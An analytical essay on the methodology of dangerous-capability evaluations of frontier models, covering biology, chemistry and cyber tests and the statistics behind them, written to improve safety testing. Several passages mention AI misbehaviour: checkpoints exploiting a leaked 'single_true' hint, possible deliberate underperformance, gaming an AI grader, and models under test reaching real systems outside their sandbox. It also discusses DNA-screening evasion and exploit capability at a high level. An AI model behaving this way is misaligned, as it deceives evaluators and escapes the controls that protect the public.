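When a model fails every one of a larger number of attempts, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives roughly the highest true success rate compatible with that result. The same reasoning works when every attempt succeeds. AISI's 12 successes in 12 attempts are compatible with any true rate above about 78%, which is enough to conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into that network. Evaluators need far fewer runs to show that a model can do something than to show that it can't.

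### Grading and reading the transcripts

Automatic grading is cheap and consistent, and it works best when success produces something a program can check. In ExploitGym, testers place a secret string on the target machine, and the model can retrieve it only by running its own code there. Multiple-choice questions are just as easy to grade, but they may be easier than the real task because the right answer is among the options. For this reason, OpenAI turned 108 multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones for one of its biology tests. Grading free-text answers requires judgment, which is slower or less reliable.

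Graders also need a rule for when a model succeeds in an unintended way. ExploitGym gives credit only if an AI judge confirms that the model used the intended flaw. This is a good rule for measuring one particular skill, but it can understate danger because an attacker can use any flaw that works. A developer that wants to estimate risk should at least report how many successes it excluded.

A faulty grader can limit how high a model scores. SEC-bench Pro measures whether models can find flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in browsers, and OpenAI used its public grader for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company later found that this grader could not reliably trace a crash to the flaw that caused it, so a model could lose points for correct work. For Astra, OpenAI added an AI agent that reads the model's work and checks whether repairing the flaw stops the attack. The fix is sensible, but it makes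 one AI system's score depend on another's judgement, so people should check a sample of the verdicts.

Experts catch problems that automatic graders don't check for. In the browser test, they noticed that Astra had broken into a version without some of the protections that ordinary users have. OpenAI then had Astra adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Without the experts' check, OpenAI would have overstated the result. SecureBio's reviewers also found possible efficiency and reliability problems in an answer that had received full marks in a biology test, so nobody knows whether the answer would work in practice.

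Testers should also read transcripts, the full logs of what the model wrote and did, because a score of zero can mean that the model lacked the ability, refused, ran out of tokens or was using a tool that crashed. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of that model. The sample came from the final version, two partly trained versions and a helpful-only version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness.

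A model can read far more transcripts than people can, but it mostly finds what someone told it to look for. People should read some as well, and the formula for repeated attempts helps estimate how many. If a fault affects 2% of runs, a reader of 50 random transcripts has a 64% chance of seeing it, and a reader of 150 has a 95% chance. These figures assume that the reader would recognize the fault, but readers often fail to when a model underperforms on purpose.

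Outside testers sometimes lack the material for this work. OpenAI reports that during AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. A tester can still see what the model did in such a run but has much less evidence about why it failed.

### Questions the model declines

OpenAI's test of tacit laboratory knowledge has 60 questions with four options each, and its cut-off is 80%, or 48 correct answers. GPT-6 Astra answered 38 correctly (63.3%), got 6 wrong, and declined the other 16, either by refusing or by giving a safe but incomplete answer. (The number 16 is calculated from the two scores OpenAI reports.) Whether the model reaches the cut-off depends on how the testers score those 16.

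| Treatment of the 16 declined questions | Calculation | Score | Against the 80% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 38/60 | 63.3% | Below |
| Credit them at chance, one in four | (38 + 4)/60 | 70.0% | Below |
| Leave them out | 38/44 | 86.4% | Above |
| Count them as correct | (38 + 16)/60 | 90.0% | Above |

Counting refusals as wrong treats unwillingness as inability. Scoring them at chance, as if the model had guessed with no relevant knowledge, gives 70%, a reasonable low estimate. Leaving them out, as SecureBio does in its tests of Astra, assumes that the model would do equally well on the questions it declined. Those questions may well be harder or more specialised, in which case 86% is too high. OpenAI counts refusals as correct and calls the result a "conservative upper bound".

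If the upper bound falls below the cut-off, the model can't have reached the cut-off, however it would have answered the remaining questions. Here the upper bound is above the cut-off, so Astra might or might not have reached it. Astra would have needed to get 10 of the 16 unanswered questions right to reach 80%. This seems likely, since it got 38 of the 44 questions it did answer, but the test doesn't establish it.

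Counting refusals as correct also lets a developer raise a model's score for dangerous knowledge by training it to refuse more. OpenAI noticed this with Astra. Some scores for the High level jumped compared with earlier models, and the company attributes most of the jump to safety training rather than new ability. Anyone comparing adjusted scores across models should therefore also check the number of refusals.

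Refusals matter much less when there are few of them. On OpenAI's virology test, Astra scored 55.8% without the adjustment and 63.1% with it, both far above the 31% cut-off. On the tacit-knowledge test, the model declined 16 questions, more than a quarter of the total, and it would be better to give those questions to a helpful-only version. OpenAI reported helpful-only scores for its Critical biology tests but relied on the adjustment for the High tests.

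### How far a score can be off

The questions in a test are a sample of those that its writers could have asked, and another set of equal quality would give a somewhat different score. For n independent questions and a score of p, the usual 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions about errors in laboratory protocols. Astra scored 48.4%, and the cut-off is 36.4%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.484 × 0.516/156), or about 8 percentage points, so the interval runs from roughly 41% to 56%, all of it above the cut-off.

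These questions are not independent, however. Experts wrote 52 protocols and three questions about each, and a model that knows a procedure well will tend to do well on all three. In the extreme case, a model gets all three questions about a protocol right or all three wrong, and the test contains only as much information as 52 questions. Putting 52 into the formula gives a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the interval runs from 35% to 62% and includes the cut-off.

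The truth lies between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between answers on the same protocol, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, the number of questions that the test is effectively worth is

156 / (1 + 2ρ)

where the 2 is the number of other questions on the same protocol. The interval reaches down to the cut-off only if ρ is above about 0.68. That would be surprising, because each question is about a different error. Most likely Astra really is above the cut-off, and OpenAI could settle the point by publishing the correlation. If refusals count as correct, the score is 63.5%, and even complete correlation doesn't bring the interval down to the cut-off.

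More runs would not narrow the interval much, because averaging over runs removes some of the random variation in a single run but doesn't add any questions. OpenAI presumably averaged several runs already, since 48.4% of 156 isn't a whole number.

The cut-off is itself an estimate from only 12 experts, and another 12 could easily have produced a figure several points higher or lower.

Error bars also matter for ProtocolQA, the only test for the High level on which Astra scored below the cut-off. It has 108 questions and a cut-off of 54%. Astra scored 41.4%, or 45.4% with refusals counted as correct. The interval around the adjusted score extends about 9 points either way, just reaching the cut-off. The result is therefore weaker evidence that Astra lacks the ability than the score alone suggests.

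Small differences between models' scores call for the same caution. Mowshowitz noted that GPT-6.2's results on the High-level biology tests were slightly lower than before. On a 60-question test, a model that fails five questions its predecessor solved and solves two its predecessor failed scores five percentage points lower. If each of those seven changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 45% of the time. Comparing the models question by question is better than comparing their totals because it leaves out the questions whose results didn't change.

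### Faults that change the score

Error bars cover only the luck of the draw, and faults in the test itself can also move the score.

| Fault | Usual effect on the score | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination (the model saw test material in training) | Too high | Better scores on old tasks than on new ones; answers that the model recalls instead of working out |
| Leaked hints | Too high | Transcripts in which the model mentions file names, variables or websites that give the answer away |
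| Broken tasks | Too low | Tasks that no model and no expert ever solves |
| Grader error | Either way | Hand-checked verdicts that differ from the automatic ones |
| Infrastructure failure | Usually too low | Crashes, empty answers, runs that end early, sudden drops from one version to the next |

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, but it has a contamination problem. Astra scored 100%, and OpenAI believes the result may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to build an attack from the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used it to take over the program. OpenAI then built a second version of the test from flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version and found two previously unknown flaws, so its ability was clearly real, even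 though contamination had probably raised the original score.

A developer may not know exactly what it trained on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that the company had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of abstract puzzles, but the company had trained on a reshuffled mixture that included the public test puzzles. The reported scores came from a set that the company had not trained on, so they remained valid. Such errors are a strong argument for withholding some test material from the developer.

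The clearest case of a leaked hint comes from a protein test that OpenAI has now retired. In each task, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Only one ever did, but OpenAI didn't tell the model this because knowing it makes the task much easier. Some interim checkpoints inferred it anyway from a variable in the test environment whose name included "single_true".

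By a rough calculation, the hint raises a guesser's chance of success from about 3% to 20%, which is two-thirds of the old 30% cut-off. This assumes that the model must name exactly the right set of binders. A guesser has 31 possible non-empty sets to choose from without the hint, and five after learning that there is only one binder. OpenAI found the leak by analysing transcripts.

On the same test, Astra scored 0.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. A model that guessed one candidate in every task should get about a fifth of them right, so lack of skill alone doesn't easily explain Astra's zero. Astra may have answered in a way that could never earn credit, such as always naming several candidates. A score below chance is a reason to read the transcripts before drawing conclusions.

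Leaks matter more when a model can search the web. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached some answers by unintended routes. In the multi-agent version of the test, an improved detection method flagged 11 such cases. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran those problems, and the model still solved 8 of them. The overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Rerunning the affected problems is fairer than marking them all wrong, because a model that takes a shortcut may also be able to solve the problem without it.

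Broken tasks lower the highest score a model can reach. OpenAI stopped using one of its tests of research ability partly because some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions. If 20% of tasks are impossible, no model can score above 80% or reach a cut-off of 85%. Before testing any model, the developer should have a person or a reference program complete every task in the same environment the model will use.

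Infrastructure failures are the most ordinary fault and perhaps the easiest to miss, because a run that fails for this reason looks much like one in which the model failed the task. Testers have to decide how to count runs that don't finish. According to Engadget, GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's network in every run "it finished". Suppose 8 of 12 runs had finished, all successfully. The success rate would be 100% of finished runs but 67% of all runs. The higher figure is the better estimate if the other runs stopped because a server crashed, and the lower one is better if the model got stuck or used up its budget. A report should give the number of runs started, the number finished, and why runs ended.

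### Rerunning on the final version

Developers often keep training a model after testing has begun, so some results will be for a version they never release. Repeating every test on the final version is safest, but isn't always possible when some tests take weeks. A developer can instead rerun all the automated tests and repeat a random sample of tasks from the slow ones. If the final version does about as well as the earlier one on the same tasks, the earlier results probably still hold. If it does clearly better, the developer has to repeat the remaining tasks too.

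A comparison with another model can also replace some of this work. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond its most capable model. If a stronger model has already been released with adequate safeguards, the developer can argue that a new model with the same safeguards adds little risk. The argument fails if the new model is weaker on average but stronger in one dangerous area, so the comparison has to include that area.

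Such comparisons require testing both models under the same conditions. Between two system cards, OpenAI changed both how it scored ExploitBench and the systems it ran the test on, which raised scores slightly. It reran its older models for the new card and warned readers not to compare the new figures directly with those in earlier cards. Readers who plot scores from successive system cards without checking for such changes may mistake their effects for gains in capability.

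Developers find some errors only after release. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026, and on September 22 it revised the scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had set up the test incorrectly. HealthBench scores do not affect the Critical or High ratings, but a similar mistake in a test that does affect them could leave a model on the market for weeks with the wrong safeguards. Developers should therefore check the configuration of those tests before release.

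## Testing for biological and chemical weapons capability

Evidence about a model's biological capability ranges from written questions, which a developer can run quickly and cheaply, to laboratory trials that take months. The written questions test troubleshooting and knowledge, some of which only a handful of specialists have. In agentic tasks, the model carries out work itself, for example by writing and running code. Other evidence comes from red-teaming by biologists and from controlled trials, in which researchers give some people a model and others only ordinary resources. The later methods in this list are closer to real use, but they have produced much less evidence.

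OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra is a good case to study because the company published the designs, cut-offs and scores of ten biology tests. It treated the model's biology capability as High but not Critical.

### Troubleshooting on paper

The four tests for the High level include Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology, Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting, and TroubleshootingBench. Astra exceeded the cut-off on all three if refusals count as correct.

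The fourth is an open-ended version of ProtocolQA. Each question presents a common published protocol with a glaring error added, describes what happened in the laboratory and asks how to fix the procedure. Astra scored 41.4%, below the 54% cut-off, which OpenAI based on the scores of 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience.

This result is odd compared with Astra's score on TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished protocols that experts wrote up from their own work. The human experts apparently found TroubleshootingBench harder, since their 80th percentile there was only 36.4%, but Astra did better on it, with 48.4%. A model that mainly recalled the literature should show the opposite pattern. The low ProtocolQA score may therefore reflect the wording of the questions or the strictness of the grading more than Astra's laboratory knowledge. OpenAI doesn't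 explain the difference, and readers would need sample questions and grading rules to settle it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examines the disclosure of this kind of methodological detail in three developers' reports.

The virology result is the most solid of the four. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Guessing would rarely work, since even four statements allow 15 possible answers. SecureBio, which supplied the questions, also ran them on a pre-release version of Astra and got 57.8% after excluding refused questions. OpenAI's own figures come to about 60% with the same exclusion. Astra scored 57.7% on a newer version of the test that SecureBio designed to be harder to pass by shortcuts.

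### Predicting what biology will do

OpenAI assesses the Critical level by looking for bottlenecks that would stop an expert. Its automated tests cover one of these, biological design. In all four current tests, the model predicts the results of real experiments. The experiments are harmless or nearly harmless, and each is a proxy for a more dangerous kind of work.

| Test | What the model predicts | What it stands in for | Cut-off | GPT-6 Astra |
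|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid packaging | How well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy assemble | Engineering viral vectors with less trial and error | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| SHP2 protein function | How single changes to a human protein affect what it does | Designing proteins with new, possibly harmful functions | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus–ACE2 cell entry | Which of three bat coronaviruses can enter cells of which mammals | Reasoning about how a virus and its host interact | 0.75 | 0.45 |
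| Phage–plasmid co-evolution | Which mutations appear next as a bacterial virus and its host's DNA evolve together | Anticipating how a virus adapts to its host's defences | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 (lower is better) |

The scores are on different scales. The capsid score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the variants in exactly the right order and about 0 if its order is random. The model learns from 5,000 labelled sequences and then ranks 1,100 new ones. The SHP2 score is an R² averaged over three laboratory assays. R² is the share of the variation between mutations that the predictions account for. OpenAI gives the model about half of the measurements and has it predict the rest. The cell-entry score is a composite.

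The phage–plasmid score measures how surprising the real mutations were, given the probabilities the model had assigned. If OpenAI averages over mutations and uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the gap of 3.18 between Astra and the cut-off means that a model at the cut-off would have given the mutations that occurred about 24 times the probability that Astra did (e^3.18 ≈ 24).

Astra was barely better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on most of these tests. Sol had scored 0.529 on capsid packaging, 0.43 on cell entry and 0.30 on SHP2, and of these three, Astra clearly improved only on SHP2. The two models were far apart in cybersecurity, so general progress doesn't automatically carry over to biological design.

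OpenAI calls the cut-offs preliminary, and for three of the four tests it says that setting one "is difficult". It set those three cut-offs using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and based the capsid cut-off on guidance from internal and external experts. Only the phage–plasmid cut-off also draws on an empirical baseline, taken from patterns of mutation in other runs of the experiment. OpenAI is still refining the tests and how it interprets them, and expects to change both the methods and the cut-offs. Nobody has shown whether a model that scores 0.50 on SHP2, or one that scores 0.60, could help design a pathogen.

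Poor scores can still help rule out capability. Predicting single mutations with half the answers supplied is much more constrained than inventing something new, so a model that does this poorly probably can't do the harder task either. But a model that scores below the cut-off isn't necessarily weak. On capsid packaging, Astra scored nearly twice as high as a simple method built on ESM-2, a free protein model, which scored 0.288.

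OpenAI is also retiring a test in which the model designed DNA sequences to attract particular proteins, because another AI model judged the designs. A model could raise its score by learning the judge's mistakes, and its sequences might not bind anything in a real cell. Astra beat a freely available design program in only 11% of cases, against a cut-off of 90%, so the flaw did not inflate this result enough to matter. The new tests avoid this flaw because they rely on laboratory measurements.

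### GPT-6.2 Astra

Mowshowitz sees a small net gain on the Critical tests for GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, despite the slight decline on the High tests. He doubts the model deserves a Critical rating in biology, but isn't sure.

A week after the release, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described laboratory tests in which proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five reported targets. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and select candidates for the laboratory, and binding to a chosen target is far from making a pathogen. But an expert user would have the same specialised models, so a test for the Critical level should assess what the expert, the general model and the specialised tools can do together, and a prediction score measures only part of that.

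OpenAI has started to look at other parts of the work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes its descriptions of several new exploratory tests:

- In Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI has 21 unpublished results from seven academics to check the estimates against, which is too few to distinguish good models from slightly better ones.
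- In EUREKA-Bench, the model invents new methods for prediction problems in biology. OpenAI scores accuracy and novelty separately.
- In a simulation by Sequitur Research, the model runs several weeks of laboratory work without guidance. It designs an experiment on harmless organisms, operates the instruments, recovers from mistakes and interprets the data.

The simulation is the most interesting of these tests. If automated equipment does the handling, a person's lack of bench skill matters much less, and OpenAI's hypothesis about the novice's main bottleneck no longer holds. However, the simulated laboratory was advanced and well resourced, and few novices could get access to one like it. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for this test.

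### What SecureBio found

SecureBio has tested a series of OpenAI models before release. In April 2026, it found that GPT-5.5 scored higher than every expert on SecureBio's written tests, while the results on agentic tasks were strong but less conclusive. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol also scored higher than every human expert on each written test. On World-Class Biology, a test of knowledge that only a few specialists have, it scored 68%, about nine points more than GPT-5.5.

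Later models did not keep improving on that test. GPT-6 Astra scored 61.6%, and GPT-6.2 Astra did not improve on that. One possible reason is that SecureBio leaves out questions a model refuses, so models that refuse different questions are effectively taking different tests. Deliberate underperformance would produce similar results. SecureBio tested a version of GPT-6 Astra that still refused some requests, and running the helpful-only version on the same questions would remove refusals as a possible explanation.

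Agentic scores also need to be compared on the same tasks. In ReproBAIT, the model has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific paper alone, and its score is the share of the original tool's performance that it recovers. SecureBio first reported 82% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a later comparison on a common set of six tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 69% and GPT-6 Astra's helpful-only version reached 83%. Astra was therefore 14 points ahead on the same tasks, a gap that would be missed by comparing its 83% with the earlier 82%. GPT-6.2 Astra recovered between 78% and 107%, depending on the task, so it sometimes outperformed the published tool.

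SecureBio also tests whether a model can get around the screening that commercial DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The helpful-only versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra all scored around 70%. SecureBio judged that the approach GPT-5.6 Sol found would be inconvenient for an attacker to carry out. The similar scores suggest that the ability has stopped improving for now, at a level high enough to make refusals on this task important.

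Outside testing made the most difference to refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an early version refused only 2.1% of the screening requests when OpenAI's separate biology classifiers were switched off. Comparable versions of earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards had blocked the task throughout, so ordinary users could not have exploited the gap. But an attacker who got past the classifiers, or a customer for whom OpenAI had switched them off, would have met almost no further resistance.

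A model that refuses one dangerous task may still answer others. SecureBio found that, after its limited release, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk questions on BioTIER, which also includes harmless and dual-use questions. The best systems refuse more than 90%. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the safe questions correctly. Readers need both figures because a model can easily refuse more dangerous questions if it also refuses harmless ones.

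### Why the strongest models fall short of the top level

Anthropic covers the same risks with two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. It concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 has CB-1 capability but not CB-2. This is close to OpenAI's rating of High but not Critical. On SecureBio's virology test, Claude Opus 5.5 scores about as well as GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic has argued that its models fall short of CB-2 more because of poor scientific judgement than because of gaps in knowledge. It treats several weaknesses as disqualifying, including poor open-ended reasoning, trouble telling workable approaches from unworkable ones, and a tendency to choose complicated solutions over practical ones. Its models have also been bad at deciding which hypotheses deserve attention and how confident to be in them. More than a dozen experts rated the help they received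 from one model that Anthropic placed below CB-2, and the median rating was 2 out of 4. They found that the model saved meaningful time but didn't consistently produce new insights. In a separate trial on writing virology protocols, the protocols still contained an average of 4.3 critical failures.

OpenAI's outside experts came to a similar view of GPT-6.2 Astra. Two leading pandemic scientists used a helpful-only version to look for sensitive information and new ideas for threats. They concluded, in words Turner quotes, that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". SecureBio's staff had found GPT-5.6 Sol useful on dual-use tasks, even to experts, but thought it needed human input because of its limited judgement.

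It's reassuring that three groups noticed much the same weakness in different models, but the evidence has two gaps. First, OpenAI's pandemic scientists used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialised knowledge, whereas the Critical threshold is about helping an expert, who would ask much better questions. Second, a human team can supply some of the judgement a model lacks. Anthropic's argument still holds if the team would have to recruit a world-leading specialist for that judgement, but it is weaker if competent PhDs can weed out the model's bad ideas themselves.

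Experts' impressions of a model's judgement also have no clear cut-off. A developer can notice when a score rises from 0.40 to 0.60, but may struggle to say when a model has stopped being poor at open-ended reasoning. The best available check is probably to give the same experts outputs from several models and from human specialists, without telling them which is which.

### The laboratory trial with novices

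None of this shows that a novice would succeed in a laboratory. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent became the first product OpenAI treated as High in biology, but the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, in which 153 novices attempted a multistage laboratory workflow. Some had language models from mid-2025, and the rest had the internet but no such models. The workflow was completed by 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6%).

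So few people finished that the trial can't give a precise estimate of the effect. A standard calculation from these counts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the two completion rates, so the models may have greatly reduced people's chances of finishing or nearly tripled them. The trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the models had raised the completion rate from 6.6% to roughly 22%.

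Hong and colleagues also looked at individual tasks, where more people succeeded. In a post-hoc analysis (one planned after seeing the data), they estimated that models made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task. The interval around this estimate includes the possibility of no effect, so it is only weak evidence of a benefit.

A modest benefit per task could still matter over a whole workflow. If a novice has a 40% chance of completing each of three independent stages, the chance of completing all three is 0.4³, or 6.4%. Multiplying each stage's probability by 1.4 raises that to 0.56³, or 17.6%, which is 2.7 times as high. An increase of that size is barely compatible with what the trial found for the full workflow. The calculation also overstates the likely gain, because the same capable people tend to succeed at every stage.

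The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it does not rule out a small or moderate benefit.

The trial provides much less evidence about the models of late 2026. These models score higher on troubleshooting and can carry out long computational tasks that someone in 2025 would have had to do alone. But many of the obstacles are physical, and a novice with a better model still has to keep a culture sterile and handle small volumes accurately. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, so developers are extrapolating from written tests in whichever direction they choose.

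### Do written tests predict laboratory success?

Sceptics of written tests can point out that developers were already treating models as dangerous in the summer of 2025, when a trial with people found no clear benefit. A plausible explanation is that the expert who writes a troubleshooting question has already noticed the problem, worked out which details matter and described them accurately. A novice at the bench may not notice the problem until days later, and may then leave out the decisive detail when asking the model for help. Success in the laboratory therefore also depends on whether the person can ask a good question and carry out the advice, which a written test doesn't measure.

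Defenders of written tests can reply that the trial was too small to contradict them, and that the tests were mainly meant to rule capability out, a use that isn't undermined by a trial in which models gave novices little help. The gap may also shrink without any change in the models' knowledge. A model that can watch the work through a camera and prompt the user for missing details no longer depends on the novice's description. Trials also take so long that the models tested are out of date when the results appear, but a developer needs an answer before release.

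The sceptics seem right that a high score on a written test is poor evidence of what a novice can do. But it still isn't safe to ignore such scores, because nobody has measured how large the gap between the two is for current models. SecureBio itself has moved in the sceptics' direction. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) says that a central aim of SecureBio's work in 2025 was to build tools that show whether a model expands harmful capability, not only whether it knows biology.

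More data could settle much of the dispute. The most useful study would give different groups models with very different scores on written tests and check whether laboratory success rises with the score. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the study would need about 320 people per group, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Researchers could use fewer people if they recorded how far each person got instead of only who finished.

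Even a large study of typical novices would not show what an attacker could do with money for better equipment and a year to keep trying instead of a few weeks. Reporting the best participants' results alongside the average would help a little.

### Chemical and nuclear weapons

OpenAI rates biological and chemical capability as one category but focuses its testing on biology, because biological threats could be more severe. A pathogen can spread from person to person, while the harm from a chemical agent is limited by how much of it an attacker can make and release. The company uses its biology tests as indicators for the whole category.

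That makes the chemical half of the rating fairly weak. Making a chemical agent takes different skills and materials from making a biological one, and a model could be good at one subject and mediocre at the other. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which describes a model built for the life sciences, includes medicinal chemistry among the model's beneficial capabilities, but the named risk tests for the combined category are all about biology. This does little harm while a model is rated High in biology anyway, provided that the resulting safeguards also cover chemistry. It would matter for a model that fell below the biology cut-offs, because low biology scores can't rule out a chemical capability.

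Nuclear weapons get less attention for other reasons. The hardest step for most attackers is getting weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, and a model's advice helps little with that. Much of the relevant knowledge is also classified, so a developer usually lacks the answers it needs to write a good test, and it couldn't publish the questions even if it had those answers. Outsiders therefore have to take most nuclear assessments on trust, including any that a government carries out for a developer.

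## Testing for cyberattack capability, and keeping the tests contained

A model can carry out an entire cyberattack during a test, so the test can cause the harm it is meant to measure. In 2026, models being evaluated at several developers reached real systems outside the test.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member firm names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but thresholds are hard to set and evaluate. OpenAI considers three catastrophic scenarios: an attack that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial controls, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions. For each, it asks whether the model reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs to find flaws, write reliable attacks, link the steps and keep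 the intrusion going; no single test covers all of these scenarios and tasks.

### The kinds of test

The simplest tests are short security puzzles, often called "capture the flag" challenges. Testers hide a secret string behind a deliberate weakness, and the model has to retrieve the string. These puzzles are easy to run and grade, but each is small and has a known solution.

In exploit benchmarks, the model has to turn flaws from real software into working attacks. In a cyber range, a simulated computer network, the model has to combine many steps to reach a goal. The slowest tests are expert-led assessments, in which specialists let the model attack current, well-protected software and check what it achieves.

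OpenAI had used its internal capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, to assess the High level. It has retired both because they are saturated, and little is lost by dropping tests that every new flagship model would pass. Anthropic had the same problem in the spring, when its Claude Mythos Preview saturated nearly all existing cyber benchmarks, according to hugobowne's summary of the model's system card (*Section 3*).

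Harder replacement tests may soon become too easy as well. GPT-6 Astra's system card was OpenAI's first to include SRE-Bench, in which a model has to work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. To avoid contamination, the benchmark's 262 challenges are derived from 19 privately developed programs. A model must meet six objectives to solve a challenge. With four tries at each challenge, Astra solved 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. The benchmark separated these two models well, but Astra's score leaves almost no room to measure improvement in later models.

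### How ExploitBench produces a score

ExploitBench covers 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets the vulnerable code, the later fix, a short description and standard development tools. An automatic grader checks for 16 signs of progress, grouped into five tiers that range from reaching the faulty code, through crashing the program and gaining partial control of its memory, to running code of the attacker's choice.

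The model makes five attempts at each flaw. If any attempt achieves code execution, the flaw counts as 16 out of 16. Otherwise, its score is the number of different signs that appeared across the five attempts, divided by 16. The benchmark score is the average over all 41 flaws:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₄₁) / 41

where each s is 1 if any attempt ran code, and otherwise the number of distinct signs divided by 16.

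Take an invented version with only three flaws:

| Flaw | Best results over five attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | One attempt runs code, four fail | 16/16 = 100% |
| B | Five different signs of progress, no code execution | 5/16 = 31% |
| C | Two different signs of progress, no code execution | 2/16 = 13% |
| Average | | 48% |

The model scores 48% although only one of its 15 attempts succeeded, so the score is not a success rate. Like pass@k, this scoring fits the case of an attacker who can retry in private. It also gives credit for partial progress, so testers can see a model improving before it completes an attack.

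Astra scored 100%, so it must have achieved code execution at least once on every flaw. It could have done this with only 41 successes in 205 attempts (20%), but each success would have had to fall on a different flaw, which is very unlikely. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would have to be about 56% for a perfect score to be as likely as not. Astra got a perfect score even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, so its true success rate on these flaws was probably higher than that.

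### Why OpenAI built a newer set

OpenAI distrusted the 100% result because the test may have been contaminated. It had seen Astra solve one task by recalling a different flaw. Such recall is still dangerous, since many computers run out-of-date software that attackers can exploit through old flaws. But it is much weaker evidence for a Critical rating, which concerns unknown flaws.

OpenAI therefore built an internal version with 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Infobae reports later results from a test on flaws disclosed in those months. GPT-6 Astra achieved code execution in 31.5% of attempts, GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5% and GPT-6.2 Astra in 53.5%.

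The 100% figure takes the best of five attempts, while the 31.5% figure is a rate per attempt, so the drop between them does not isolate the effect of contamination. A model with a 31.5% chance per attempt on every flaw would succeed at least once in five attempts on about 85% of them. The real share would be lower, because a model fails on some flaws every time. The newer flaws may also be harder. OpenAI could narrow down the cause by publishing per-attempt rates for both sets.

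Twenty flaws is also a small sample. If success depended entirely on which flaw the model faced, the 95% margin of error on GPT-6 Astra's 31.5% would be plus or minus about 20 percentage points. The set is free of contamination only for models whose training data ended before the flaws became public, so anyone reading the November results also needs to know GPT-6.2's training cutoff.

### From the evidence to the Critical rating

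Both versions of ExploitBench test whether a model can build an attack using a flaw it has been given. The first of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical also requires the model to find the flaws itself, in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Astra found and used two unknown flaws while working on the newer version, but OpenAI relied on its experts for a proper test of the model's ability to find flaws.

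OpenAI's experts gave Astra two hardened targets, a browser and an operating system. Astra's browser attack ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours. In most AI-assisted security research, a person steers the model away from dead ends. OpenAI forbade this in these tests, so the results are good evidence of what Astra can do without human direction.

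Two targets do not amount to "many", and the evidence of breadth came mainly from Irregular, whose FrontierCyber suite tests a model on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws affecting browsers, phones and cloud databases. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that offensive use of the model could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group. Its success rate at evading detection was 52%, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

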